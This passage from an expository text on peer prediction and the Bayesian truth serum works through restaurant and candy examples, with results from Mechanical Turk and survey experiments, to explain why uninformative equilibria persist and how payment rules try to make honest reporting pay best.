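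Another scoring rule would not solve the problem, because the theorem by Jurca and Faltings (2005) mentioned earlier covers any payments that make honesty a strict equilibrium with two people, two answers and one task. The proof below assumes that the same rule pays both people, that seeing 1 makes it more likely that the other person saw 1, and that the two sometimes see different things.

Let *h*(*r*, *s*) be the payment for reporting *r* when the other person reports *s*. Define the gain from matching each answer:

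*G*₁ = *h*(1, 1) − *h*(2, 1) and *G*₂ = *h*(2, 2) − *h*(1, 2).

Honesty is strictly best after seeing 1 if P(1|1)*G*₁ > P(2|1)*G*₂, and after seeing 2 if P(2|2)*G*₂ > P(1|2)*G*₁. Multiply the first inequality by P(2|2) and the second by P(2|1), then add them. The terms in *G*₂ cancel, which leaves

[P(1|1) − P(1|2)] × *G*₁ > 0.

The bracket is positive by assumption, so *G*₁ is positive. Cancelling the terms in *G*₁ instead shows that *G*₂ is also positive. A person whose partner always reports 1 therefore loses by reporting anything else, and the same holds for 2. Both constant profiles are therefore strict equilibria.

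For the second half of the proof, consider what an honest pair earns. When the other person reports 1, an honest participant receives either *h*(1, 1) or the smaller amount *h*(2, 1). When the other reports 2, she receives either *h*(2, 2) or the smaller amount *h*(1, 2). Her average payment is therefore less than

P(1) × *h*(1, 1) + P(2) × *h*(2, 2).

This is a weighted average of the payments from the two constant profiles, so at least one profile must pay more than honesty. In the restaurant example, the weighted average is 0.818. Sometimes only one constant profile pays more than honesty. With the rare answer, for example, honesty pays 0.801 under the Brier rule, while always reporting 1 pays 0.983 and always reporting 2 pays 0.111.

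Miller and colleagues offer a partial remedy for groups of three or more. The centre subtracts somebody else's payment from each person's payment, chosen so that the person's own report doesn't affect the amount subtracted. This leaves incentives unchanged and makes the payments add up to zero. Miller and colleagues point out that collusion can then no longer make every rater better off. Honest visitors would average 0.582 − 0.582 = 0, and visitors who always report 1 would average 0.851 − 0.851 = 0. But these averages include only the payments, so if looking costs 0.20, the honest visitors are still 0.20 worse off.

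### Comparing each report with several others

The proof requires that there be only one other report. With several, the centre can distinguish ordinary agreement from unanimity, and in 2009 Jurca and Faltings used this to discourage constant answers. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) explains the method and then describes an experiment with it. The designer writes linear inequalities that make honesty an equilibrium, adds conditions against constant answers, and has a computer find payments that satisfy them all. With at least four participants and payments that depend on everyone's reports, the designer can either remove the equilibria in which everyone gives the same fixed answer or make them pay less than honesty.

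A simple rule for four restaurant visitors shows the principle. Each visitor earns 1 if exactly two of the other three match her report, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the others are honest. A visitor who saw 1 expects exactly two of them to report 1 with probability 0.269, and exactly two to report 2 with probability 0.128. For a visitor who saw 2, these probabilities are 0.157 and 0.359. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, with an average payment of 0.309. If all four always report 1, each agrees with three others and earns nothing. This is still an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a visitor who switches alone also earns nothing.

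A small prize removes the equilibrium in which everyone always reports 1. Suppose a visitor whose report differs from all three others receives 0.10. If the others always report 1, a visitor now gains by reporting 2. Honesty remains a strict equilibrium and pays 0.319.

Other uninformative equilibria survive, however, and some pay well. If three visitors always report 1 and the fourth always reports 2, the three earn 1 each and the fourth earns 0.10, and any of them would earn less by switching. Strangers would struggle to arrange this because they would have to agree on who reports 2. The equilibrium in which every visitor tosses a fair coin needs no such agreement and pays each of them 0.388, which is also more than honesty pays. The prize also creates a new equilibrium close to the one it removed, in which each visitor reports 1 with probability 0.967 whatever she saw and earns 0.094.

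A better choice of payments might do more to discourage coin tossing, but Jurca and Faltings addressed only equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy without randomising and, as Kong and colleagues note, left the analysis of randomised equilibria as an open problem. Their method also requires the designer to know the prior, including the joint distribution of several people's signals.

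### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues accept that the constant equilibria exist and try to make them pay less than honesty. They first find every equilibrium of the original mechanism when there are two possible answers and signals are positively correlated. They prove there are always between seven and nine equilibria, and that within each one, everyone uses the same strategy.

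The break-even probability is the chance of the other person reporting 1 at which a participant expects the same payment from reporting 1 or 2. She should report 1 if she thinks the chance is higher than this, and 2 if she thinks it is lower. Under the Brier rule, the break-even probability is halfway between the two forecasts, or 0.530 in the restaurant example. All nine equilibria exist at that value.

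| What everyone does | Chance of reporting 1 after seeing 1 | Chance of reporting 1 after seeing 2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.851 |
| Always report 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Report honestly | 1 | 0 | 0.582 |
| Swap the answers | 0 | 1 | 0.574 |
| Sometimes misreport 2 | 1 | 0.295 | 0.563 |
| Swap, with exceptions after 2 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.539 |
| Swap, with exceptions after 1 | 0.354 | 1 | 0.528 |
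| Sometimes misreport 1 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.510 |
| Ignore the signal and randomise | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.424 |

Kong and colleagues call only the two constant profiles "uninformative", so their "informative" equilibria include the last row, where the reports carry no information.

Their repair has two steps. The first is to choose the scoring rule that gives honesty the largest advantage over every equilibrium except the constant ones, with payments between 0 and 1. For the restaurant prior, their formulas approach a rule that pays 0.90 when both report 1, 1.00 when both report 2, 0.40 for reporting 2 when the other reports 1, and nothing for reporting 1 when the other reports 2. At exactly these values, swapping is still an equilibrium and pays 0.73, compared with 0.72 for honesty.

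Raising the 0.40 to 0.41 removes the swap equilibrium by changing the break-even probability to 0.671. If everyone else swaps, a visitor who saw 2 expects another visitor to report 1 with probability 0.667, which is now too low for her to report 1 herself. The expected payment is 0.7215 for honesty and 0.7005 for the best of the other non-constant equilibria. This change can work against relabelling because the rule uses the prior. It fails if the two signals are equally common, since swapping then always pays the same as honesty.

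The constant profiles still pay 0.90 and 1.00. The second step is to subtract a fixed penalty from a participant's payment whenever all the other participants give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect the penalty, so the equilibria stay the same and only their payments change. Participants in a constant profile incur the penalty every time, while honest participants incur it only when everyone else happens to have seen the same thing, which becomes rare in a large group if restaurants vary and opinions about each are mixed.

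Let *t* be the payment for honesty before the penalty, Δ its lead over the other non-constant equilibria, and ε the probability that all the others see the same signal. The penalty has to lie between

(1 − *t*) / (1 − ε) and Δ / ε.

A penalty above the lower limit makes the constant profiles yield less than honesty, and keeping it below the upper limit ensures that honest people lose less from occasional penalties than their lead. Kong and colleagues set the penalty at the midpoint, using the largest lead that any rule can reach or approach. A suitable penalty exists only if ε is less than Δ / (1 − *t* + Δ), which sets a minimum size for the group.

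With the adjusted restaurant payments, this takes 16 visitors to the same restaurant, each scored against one other chosen at random. The probability that the other 15 all see the same thing is then 0.063, and the penalty can be anything from 0.298 to 0.334. With a penalty of 0.32, honest reporting pays 0.7015, always reporting 2 pays 0.68 and always reporting 1 pays 0.58. The same guarantee would take 22 visitors with the ordinary Brier payments. For a less favourable prior, in which the share of people who see 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, Kong and colleagues calculate that it takes at most 30 participants.

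The honest equilibrium now pays more than any other, but the constant equilibria are still strict. If everyone else always reports 2, a visitor incurs the penalty whatever she reports. Before the penalty, she earns 1.00 by also reporting 2 and nothing by reporting 1, so the group can stay in that equilibrium. With 16 visitors, honesty's lead over always reporting 2 is only about 0.02, and any larger cost of looking would eliminate it. A bigger group allows a bigger penalty, because honest visitors trigger it less often.

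### Whether honesty is the natural choice

Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium *focal* if it pays everyone strictly more than any other equilibrium. In Schelling's sense, an option is focal if people expect one another to choose it. Because the first definition depends on payments and the second on people's expectations, an equilibrium can be focal in one sense but not the other.

Miller and colleagues relied on the second sense. In Gao and colleagues' summary of the argument, participants are likely to settle on honesty because they have little opportunity to communicate and may have ethical reasons to prefer it. An honest participant also doesn't need to work out which constant answer the others have chosen. The centre can make collusion harder by choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in, and by sending items with suspicious rating patterns to an outside expert.

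However, random matching does little to prevent a constant answer that everyone finds independently. Participants who see the four Brier payments for the restaurant can tell that two reports of 1 pay the most, and they can act on this without talking to each other. Gao and colleagues object that the argument for honesty has little theoretical or empirical support. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and may depend on whether participants see the payments and what the operator tells them. Kong and colleagues point out that a real surveyor would have good reason to encourage honesty, whereas an experimenter who shows only the payments does not encourage it.

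## What paid participants did in experiments

Miller and colleagues expected participants to settle on honest reporting even when other equilibria paid more. Gao and colleagues tested this in the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, paying Mechanical Turk workers to play a game. Most players did not settle on honest reporting, even under payment rules that made constant answers unattractive, but workers who received a fixed payment mostly reported honestly.

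### The candy game

The instructions used a story about Halloween. Some children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at a type A house and 70% at a type B house, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one piece at random. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them according to their claims.

The signal is the candy a player draws, and the report is the candy the player claims to have drawn. A player who drew M&M's should believe there is a 0.589 probability that another player did too. For gummy bears, the probability is 0.664.

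The main experiment had 1,988 players, and a pilot brought the total recruited to 3,533. Players went through an 11-page tutorial and had to score at least 80% on a quiz. The instructions said any claim was acceptable and the clown couldn't check it. Groups stayed together for the whole game. Members couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Everyone earned $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

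| Treatment | Players per game | Rounds | Games analysed | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 103 | Constant answers pay more than honesty, and M&M's pays most |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 104 | Both constant answers pay the same, and more than honesty |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 103 | No equilibrium in which all four give the same constant answer |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 103 | Constant answers pay much less than honesty |
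| 5 (control) | 1 | 20 | 411 | Fixed payment of 0.90 per round |

In the first two treatments, a player's payment depended on her own report and that of one other player, whom the program picked at random.

| | Other reports M&M's | Other reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1: report M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1: report gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Treatment 2: report M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
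| Treatment 2: report gummy bears | 0.10 | 1.50 |

If everyone reports honestly, each player expects to earn 0.91 per round in treatment 1 and 0.98 in treatment 2. If everyone always reports M&M's, each earns 1.50 in both treatments. If everyone always reports gummy bears, each earns 1.20 in treatment 1 and 1.50 in treatment 2.

Treatments 3 and 4 used the method of Jurca and Faltings, in which payments depend on all three of the other reports.

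| Number of others reporting M&M's | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 3: report M&M's | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Treatment 3: report gummy bears | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Treatment 4: report M&M's | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Treatment 4: report gummy bears | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In treatment 3, four players who all give the same answer earn 0.80 each, but any one of them could earn 0.90 by switching, so this is no longer an equilibrium. If everyone is honest, each earns 0.91. Two kinds of uninformative equilibrium remain. In one, three players always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other, which pays the three 1.50 each and the fourth 0.90. In the other, everyone answers by tossing a fair coin, which pays 0.81. In treatment 4, everyone always giving the same answer is an equilibrium again, but it pays only 0.15, while honesty pays 0.50.

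### Working out who was honest

A player who draws M&M's and reports M&M's may be honest, or she may report M&M's every time. To tell these apart, Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state, here the player's strategy, changes over time and influences what is observed. They described a strategy by the probability of reporting M&M's after drawing M&M's and the probability of reporting M&M's after drawing gummy bears. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always reporting M&M's is (1, 1).

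In each round, a player either keeps her strategy or switches, with probabilities that depend only on her current strategy. One algorithm searches for the strategies and switching probabilities that make the observed reports most likely. A second algorithm then finds the most likely sequence of strategies for each player.

Gao and colleagues didn't specify the strategies in advance, but most of the four that the model estimated for each treatment were close to simple ones. In treatment 1, for example, two of them were (0.99, 0.04), which is nearly honest, and (1.00, 0.99), which is nearly always reporting M&M's. Players typically kept a strategy for about ten rounds. The model doesn't account for how players may react to one another, but a simpler method that compared reports directly with each equilibrium gave almost the same results.

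| Treatment | Honest players | Other common behaviour | Games in an uninformative equilibrium by the end | Games in the honest equilibrium by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 15% throughout | A third always reported M&M's, and another third switched to it | About 46%, on M&M's | About 5% |
| 2 | 32% at the start | Most honest players who switched chose gummy bears | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% |
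| 3 | 20% throughout | Over half reported almost at random | 11% tossing coins, under 5% split three to one | None |
| 4 | 16% throughout | 26% always reported M&M's by the end | Under 2%, on M&M's | None |
| Control | Two-thirds throughout | | | |

Removing the constant equilibria, or making them pay badly, kept groups out of them but didn't make players honest. Players were far more honest under the fixed payment than under any of the four peer prediction rules.

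Treatments 3 and 4 had no honest games, but a game counts as honest only if all four players are honest at once. If 20% of players are honest, a random group of four has a 0.16% chance of containing only honest players. Comparing the shares of individual players who were honest is fairer, and that gap is still large.

### Why honesty did not take hold

Honesty was an equilibrium in every treatment, but many players faced others who were not honest. In treatment 1, if more than 21% of the other players always report M&M's and the rest are honest, a player who draws gummy bears does better by reporting M&M's. About a third of players reported M&M's from beginning to end, so an honest player could usually have earned more by doing the same.

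A similar calculation helps explain why players in treatment 2 chose gummy bears, although both constant answers paid the same. A player with M&M's should stop reporting honestly once 15% of the others always report gummy bears, whereas a player with gummy bears should stop only once 25% always report M&M's. In the exit survey, players said they chose gummy bears deliberately after realising that they were the more common candy.

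In treatment 3, any report pays 0.81 when the other three players choose theirs by coin toss, so a player among confused players gained nothing from honesty. In treatment 4, when the others report by coin toss, always reporting M&M's pays 0.63 and honesty pays 0.52. Players in treatment 4 earned 0.57 on average, more than the 0.50 they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

One of Lehmann's objections to the experiment is that honest reporting took no effort, because players only had to repeat what they had drawn, and this favours the fixed payment. Gao and colleagues accept this point and suggest that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play. If players had to work to see their candy, fewer might do so under a fixed payment, but constant answers would also become more attractive because they require no work.

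Lehmann also notes that the instructions explained the payments but not the purpose of the mechanism, so players had to discover for themselves that honesty would pay if others were honest too. They played many rounds with the same partners, which gave them time to learn to coordinate. Repeated games can have equilibria that a single round does not, so Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups after every round in future experiments. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, since a third of the players in treatment 1 reported M&M's in every round, including the first, when they had not yet seen anyone else's report.

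Players in the control were alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the control differed from the other treatments in more than the payment rule, which weakens the comparison.

### Counting cameras in a crowd

A second experiment from the same year gave a more favourable result. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Some workers first read that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, which was meant to bias their answers. Others read that the average was 34, or read no number.

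One group was paid for output agreement with a small tolerance. Each worker earned $0.01, plus a $0.04 bonus if their count came within one of another worker's. Another group was paid under the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an unexpected answer. These workers earned a bonus of $0.01 for a match close to the announced average and $0.06 for any other match. The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

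| Payment | No number given | Told 60 | Told 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.05 | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat $0.01 | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for any match | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Bigger bonus for an unexpected match | not run | 0.80 | 2.17 |

Workers who received the bonus for any match could have earned it every time by all answering 60, a number they had just read. Their average count would then have been off by 26. It was actually off by 3.34, which would be expected if about one worker in eight had copied the 60 and the others had averaged the correct count of 34. Under the Peer Truth Serum, everyone could have earned the larger bonus by agreeing on an arbitrary number, such as 10, but the answers peaked at the correct count.

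Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), suggest that workers found it harder to coordinate here because there were many possible answers. A player who guesses at random which constant answer the others will choose is right half the time with two candies, but almost always wrong with dozens of possible counts and no number that stands out. This explanation fits the Peer Truth Serum, where workers had no obvious number to agree on, better than it fits the simple matching bonus, where the number 60 stood out.

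Faltings and colleagues kept only each worker's first attempt at the image, so workers could not learn from earlier rounds. They criticise the candy experiment for using a repeated game that required no real effort, which they consider far from ordinary crowd work. Because the two experiments differed in the number of answers, the repetition and the task, comparing them cannot separate the effects of these differences.

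It is also unclear how much the bonuses improved the counts. When workers had read the number 60, those paid by the Peer Truth Serum did significantly better than those paid a flat $0.05, but their advantage over workers with the simple matching bonus narrowly missed statistical significance. Workers paid a flat $0.01 did slightly better than those with the matching bonus, both when they had read 60 and when they had read nothing. A group's average can also be accurate even if many of its members are careless, provided their errors cancel out.

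### Betting on other people's answers

Later experiments have tested whether such payments make people work harder. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) uses a rule simple enough to explain in full. Anyone who reports 1 receives the share of people who report 1 minus the share everyone expected beforehand. Anyone who reports 2 receives the negative of that amount. If everybody gives the same answer, the operator cancels the bets.

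In the restaurant example, the expected share of 1s is 0.55. A visitor who saw 1 expects that share to be 0.727, so honest reporting has an expected payment of 0.177. For a visitor who saw 2, the expected payment is 0.217. The average is 0.195, while every constant answer pays zero. Constant answers are still strict equilibria in a large group, because someone who reports 2 when everyone else reports 1 puts the bets back into effect and loses about 0.45.

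In the first experiment, 210 students saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and guessed which box in each pair was the "actual" one. Before guessing, they could draw a ball from the actual box, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits. Getting information therefore took effort, unlike in the candy game. Peer betting, which bases payment on other people's answers, raised the share of tasks in which students did the counting by 16 percentage points compared with a flat fee (95% confidence interval 5 to 27 points). Paying for correct guesses raised it by 23 points.

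In a second experiment, Baillon and colleagues asked people in Britain whether they had broken COVID-19 guidance, for example by standing too close to someone in a queue. More people admitted it under peer betting than under a flat fee. The true rate is unknown, but people have a reason to understate such behaviour, so the increase probably reflects greater honesty.

Lehmann also describes a 2023 study by Timko and colleagues in which a version of the Peer Truth Serum slightly but significantly improved data from online workers. He cautions that participants may not have understood the mechanism, and considers the experimental evidence across the field limited and generally weak.

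### Models of people who learn

Simulations can show where learning might lead under many more payment rules than anyone could test with paid participants. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes use *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average spread through the population. If *x* is the share of people using a strategy, *U* is what it earns and *A* is the average earnings in the population, then *x* changes at the rate

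*x* × (*U* − *A*).

Suppose that, under output agreement in the restaurant example, some people are honest and the rest always report 1. The earlier calculation showed that honesty pays better as long as fewer than 25% of people always report 1, so honesty spreads if more than 75% start out honest and dies out if fewer do. The threshold falls to about 70% with the Brier payments, so the scoring rule helps only a little. With the payments in the first candy treatment, the threshold is 79%, above the two-thirds of players who were honest in the control.

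Shnayder and colleagues also simulated Jurca and Faltings's method for removing constant equilibria. The simulated populations still ended up very close to constant answers, near equilibria like the one the small prize created in the four-visitor example.

They then estimated signal probabilities from 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another. For each of 104 questions, they started the simulation from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how often it ended in honesty. Mechanisms that compare answers across several tasks generally did much better than output agreement and scoring-rule peer prediction. Correlated agreement, which a later section covers, was the most reliable. The results assume the students' grades were honest, and random starting mixtures may understate how honest people are initially.

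Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove a related result for two participants who learn over a long series of tasks, each with two possible answers. In their version of correlated agreement, a participant gains a point if her report matches her partner's on the current task and loses a point if it matches her partner's report on the previous task.

Someone who always reports 1 gains a point whenever her partner reports 1, and loses it on the next task. Her total therefore stays between −1 and 1, however long she plays. The totals from honesty and from swapping the answers always add up to zero, so at any point at least one of them is zero or higher. Once honesty is ahead for both participants, they choose it more often, which increases its lead. The same can happen with swapping.

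If both people base their choices on what each strategy would have earned so far, and almost always choose one that is far ahead, they end up both honest or both swapping with probability 1. A later revision of the paper fixed a flaw in the proof by requiring that people stop experimenting quickly enough as the lead grows. Without this condition, it still becomes almost certain that both are honest or both swap in any given round, but occasional lapses might never stop.

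A weaker assumption about learning, that participants have *no regret*, doesn't guarantee honesty. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned her more per round on average. Feng and colleagues prove that under any mechanism that bases each payment on a fixed number of recent rounds, two people can agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals but leaves neither of them with regret.

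## The Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction with a scoring rule, the operator must know the common prior to turn each report into a forecast. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed asking participants for the forecast instead. In his mechanism, the Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a high score. Participants must still share a prior, but the operator doesn't need to know it.

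Uninformative equilibria survive here too. However, they pay nothing on average, and someone who leaves one alone usually loses nothing by it.

### Two reports and two scores

Let *x*ₖ be the share of people who give answer *k*. Let *ȳ*ₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, which is the exponential of their average logarithm. Someone who answers *k* receives an *information score* of

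ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ).

This is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is less common. A person who predicts the shares *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ also receives a *prediction score* of

α × [*x*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *x*₁) + … + *x*ₘ ln(*p*ₘ / *x*ₘ)].

The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule minus an amount that one person in a large group can't affect. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. The operator chooses the weight α, which must be positive.

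Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why people should expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, using a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return. People who have exaggerated tend to think it is more common than people who haven't do. They also realise that the average prediction includes the lower guesses of people who haven't, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. People who haven't exaggerated expect the same of "no".

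In the restaurant example, someone who saw 1 expects 72.7% of visitors to answer 1. She also expects 72.7% of visitors to share her prediction and the rest to predict 33.3%, which gives an average prediction of 62.0%. Someone who saw 2 expects 66.7% of visitors to answer 2 and the average prediction for 2 to be 53.5%.

The argument also works for people who expect to be in the minority. In the earlier example with a rare answer, someone who saw 2 expects only 33.3% of people to have seen it, but she expects the average prediction of that share to be 17.2%, so she has a reason to report 2.

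The Bayesian truth serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, in which students willing to wear a "Repent" sign around campus gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than unwilling students did. Psychologists first described this as a bias, the "false consensus" effect. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, since one's own opinion is a sample of one.

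### What honest and empty answers earn

Suppose a very large number of people visit the same restaurant, and all of them answer and predict honestly. Their scores depend on which kind of restaurant it is.

| | Noisy kind | Quiet kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer 1 | 0.862 | 0.238 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for 1 | 0.653 | 0.401 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for 2 | 0.308 | 0.539 |
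| Information score for answering 1 | 0.278 | −0.523 |
| Information score for answering 2 | −0.806 | 0.346 |

A visitor who saw 1 assigns probability 0.784 to the noisy kind. She therefore expects an information score of 0.105 from answering 1 and −0.557 from answering 2. A visitor who saw 2 expects 0.170 from answering 2 and −0.401 from answering 1. The average information score for honest answers is 0.55 × 0.105 + 0.45 × 0.170 = 0.134.

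When others answer honestly, a person also has a reason to look. If she doesn't look, her best answer is 1, which earns an average information score of −0.123. Looking raises that score by 0.257 and improves her prediction, which adds another 0.079 if α is 1. The total gain of 0.336 exceeds the cost of 0.20 assumed earlier.

Suppose that everyone ignores the restaurant, answers 1 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45, and predicts these shares. Both answers are as common as predicted, so each has an information score of ln 1 = 0, and the prediction scores are also zero. Nobody can gain by changing their answer or prediction, so this is an equilibrium. It isn't strict, because a different answer also scores zero. The same is true for any other fixed probabilities, as long as people use both answers.

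Honest answers can score higher than random ones even when few people are honest. If 10% of visitors answer honestly and the rest still draw answers at random without looking, the honest visitors earn an average information score of 0.036 and the others about −0.002, assuming everyone makes the best prediction they can. Under output agreement, when the rest always said 1, honesty scored higher only if more than 75% of people were honest.

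### The weight on predictions

The choice of α determines how much honesty earns in total. A share *x*ₖ of people give answer *k*, so the average information score is

*D* = *x*₁ ln(*x*₁ / *ȳ*₁) + … + *x*ₘ ln(*x*ₘ / *ȳ*ₘ).

The average of ln *p*ₖ over all participants is ln *ȳ*ₖ, by the definition of the geometric mean. The average prediction score is therefore α times the same sum with each fraction inverted, which equals −α*D*. The average total score is then (1 − α)*D*.

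If α is 1, the scores add up to zero whatever people report. As with Miller and colleagues' balanced payments, the group can't raise its total by adopting any shared plan, including honest reporting. Honest visitors average 0.134 − 0.134 = 0.

With α at 0.5, honest visitors average 0.067 and those in the empty equilibrium still average zero. The drawback is that visitors can now gain by colluding. If everyone answered by coin toss but predicted that 90% would choose answer 1, each would average 0.255. This isn't an equilibrium, since any one of them would earn more by predicting 50%, so the group would need a way to enforce the agreement.

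### When everyone gives the same answer

If everyone answers 1 and predicts that everyone will, the information score for answer 2 is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined. Whether a lone dissenter gains or loses depends entirely on how the operator defines the score in this case.

*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) sets the score for an unused answer to zero. Answering 2 then scores the same as answering 1, so the equilibrium is weak. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) presents Prelec's version for finite groups, in which the operator adds one imaginary vote for each answer before calculating the shares. With 100 people who always say 1, the share of 2s counts as 1%, so the best prediction is also 1%. Both answers then score zero, and the equilibrium is again weak.

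A less careful rule can produce a strict equilibrium. Suppose the operator counts only real votes but raises any prediction of 0% to 1%. In a group of 50, a single answer of 2 makes up 2% of the total and scores ln(2%/1%) = ln 2 = 0.69, so the dissenter gains. In a group of 1,000, it makes up 0.1% and scores ln(0.1%/1%) = ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the dissenter loses, which makes the equilibrium strict.

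Under the more careful rules, a small honest minority again changes the incentives. Suppose nearly everyone always says 1 without looking, but a tiny share of a very large population is honest, and everyone's predictions allow for this. A visitor who saw 2 then expects an information score of about 0.27 from saying so and about zero from saying 1. The score depends on the ratio of an answer's actual share to its predicted share, which can be large even when both shares are tiny, as they are for 2. In practice, people may not be able to predict such small shares accurately. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, for instance, participants could only choose predictions in steps of ten percentage points.

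### What Prelec proved

Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, summarises the main theorem. Honest answers and predictions form the only strict equilibrium, apart from relabellings, under these conditions:

- there are infinitely many participants;
- they share a common prior;
- people with different signals expect different distributions of answers;
- participants care only about their scores.

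Cvitanić and colleagues give an argument for uniqueness when α is 1 and nobody randomises. In a strict equilibrium, everyone with the same signal must give the same answer. If two different signals also led to the same answer, some answer would go unused. Because the scores add up to zero, at least one person must score zero or less. That person could switch to the unused answer and score zero, so the equilibrium can't be strict.

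The theorem does not rule out weak equilibria, including the uninformative ones. Prelec's original paper separately shows that honesty gives each person at least as high an expected information score as any other equilibrium. Kong and colleagues point out that this guarantee isn't strict, so other equilibria may give the same score, and that it requires an infinite population even for honesty to be an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only the information score. When α is 1, the total score averages zero in every equilibrium.

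### Three visitors instead of infinitely many

The original mechanism can fail badly in a small group. With three visitors, the finite version scores a person's answer using a share calculated from only one other visitor's answer and the two imaginary votes. If that visitor answered 1, the share of 1s is 2/3, but the visitor predicted 72.7%, so 1 counts as less common than predicted. Someone who saw 1 expects an information score of −0.063 per comparison for answering honestly and 0.146 for answering 2.

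Witkowski and Parkes find the same failure in their own example. A larger group can fix the problem, but the required size depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know. They therefore design a version for questions with two possible answers that makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more people.

Call the three visitors Ann, Ben and Cath. To score Ann's answer, the operator starts from Ben's prediction *y* of the share of 1s, then raises it by the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y* if Ann answered 1, or lowers it by the same amount if she answered 2. The operator treats the result, *q*, as a forecast of the probability that Cath answers 1 and scores it with a rescaled Brier rule, which pays 2*q* − *q*² if Cath answers 1 and 1 − *q*² if she answers 2. Ann's own prediction earns a second payment under the same rule.

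Suppose that Ann saw 1 and Ben saw 2. Ben predicts that Cath will see 1 with probability 0.333, but someone who knew both signals would put the probability at 0.485. An honest answer from Ann raises the forecast to 0.667, and a lie lowers it to 0. Whatever the two saw, adding Ann's signal to Ben's moves the probability in the same direction as her honest answer moves the forecast. The honest forecast is therefore closer to the probability given both signals, and earns more on average under the Brier rule. A visitor who saw 1 expects to earn 0.791 by answering honestly and 0.663 by lying. For a visitor who saw 2, the figures are 0.745 and 0.589.

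This version again has an uninformative equilibrium that pays well. If all three always answer 1 and predict that everyone will, Ben's prediction is 1 and the operator cannot move it in either direction. The forecast of Cath's answer is then perfect whatever Ann says. Each visitor earns the maximum of 2.00, compared with an average of 1.56 for honest reporting. The equilibrium is weak, since Ann could change her answer without losing anything, but the group has a good reason to seek it out. Kong and Schoenebeck criticise the method for not solving the problem of multiple equilibria.

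### How far honesty can beat the alternatives

Kong and Schoenebeck's impossibility result, which an earlier section illustrated with two answers, also covers mechanisms that ask for predictions. The predictions provide some information about the prior, but people who swap their answers can also swap their predictions, so the mechanism cannot detect the relabelling. In the truth serum, this swap exchanges the rows for 1 and 2 in the table of scores and leaves everyone's payment unchanged.

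The same argument applies with three answers. If everyone replaces each answer with the next, and the last with the first, relabelled reports under a prior A look like honest ones under a prior B, those under B look like honest ones under a prior C, and those under C look like honest ones under A. Honest reporting can't score higher than relabelling under all three priors, because honest reports would have to score higher under A than under B, higher under B than under C, and higher under C than under A.

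The best a mechanism can still do is make honesty tie with relabellings and beat everything else. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes close. It starts from payments that make honesty a strict equilibrium. Each person earns a score for predicting a randomly chosen participant's answer, and loses points if that participant gave the same answer but a different prediction. Honest people who saw the same thing make the same prediction, so they avoid this penalty.

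The operator then splits the participants into two groups and deducts what each group earns from the other's payments, so that these payments add up to zero. Finally, each person receives an amount that depends only on two other participants' answers and predictions, so it doesn't affect anyone's incentives. If the two gave different answers, the amount grows with the difference between their predictions. If they gave the same answer but different predictions, it is negative.

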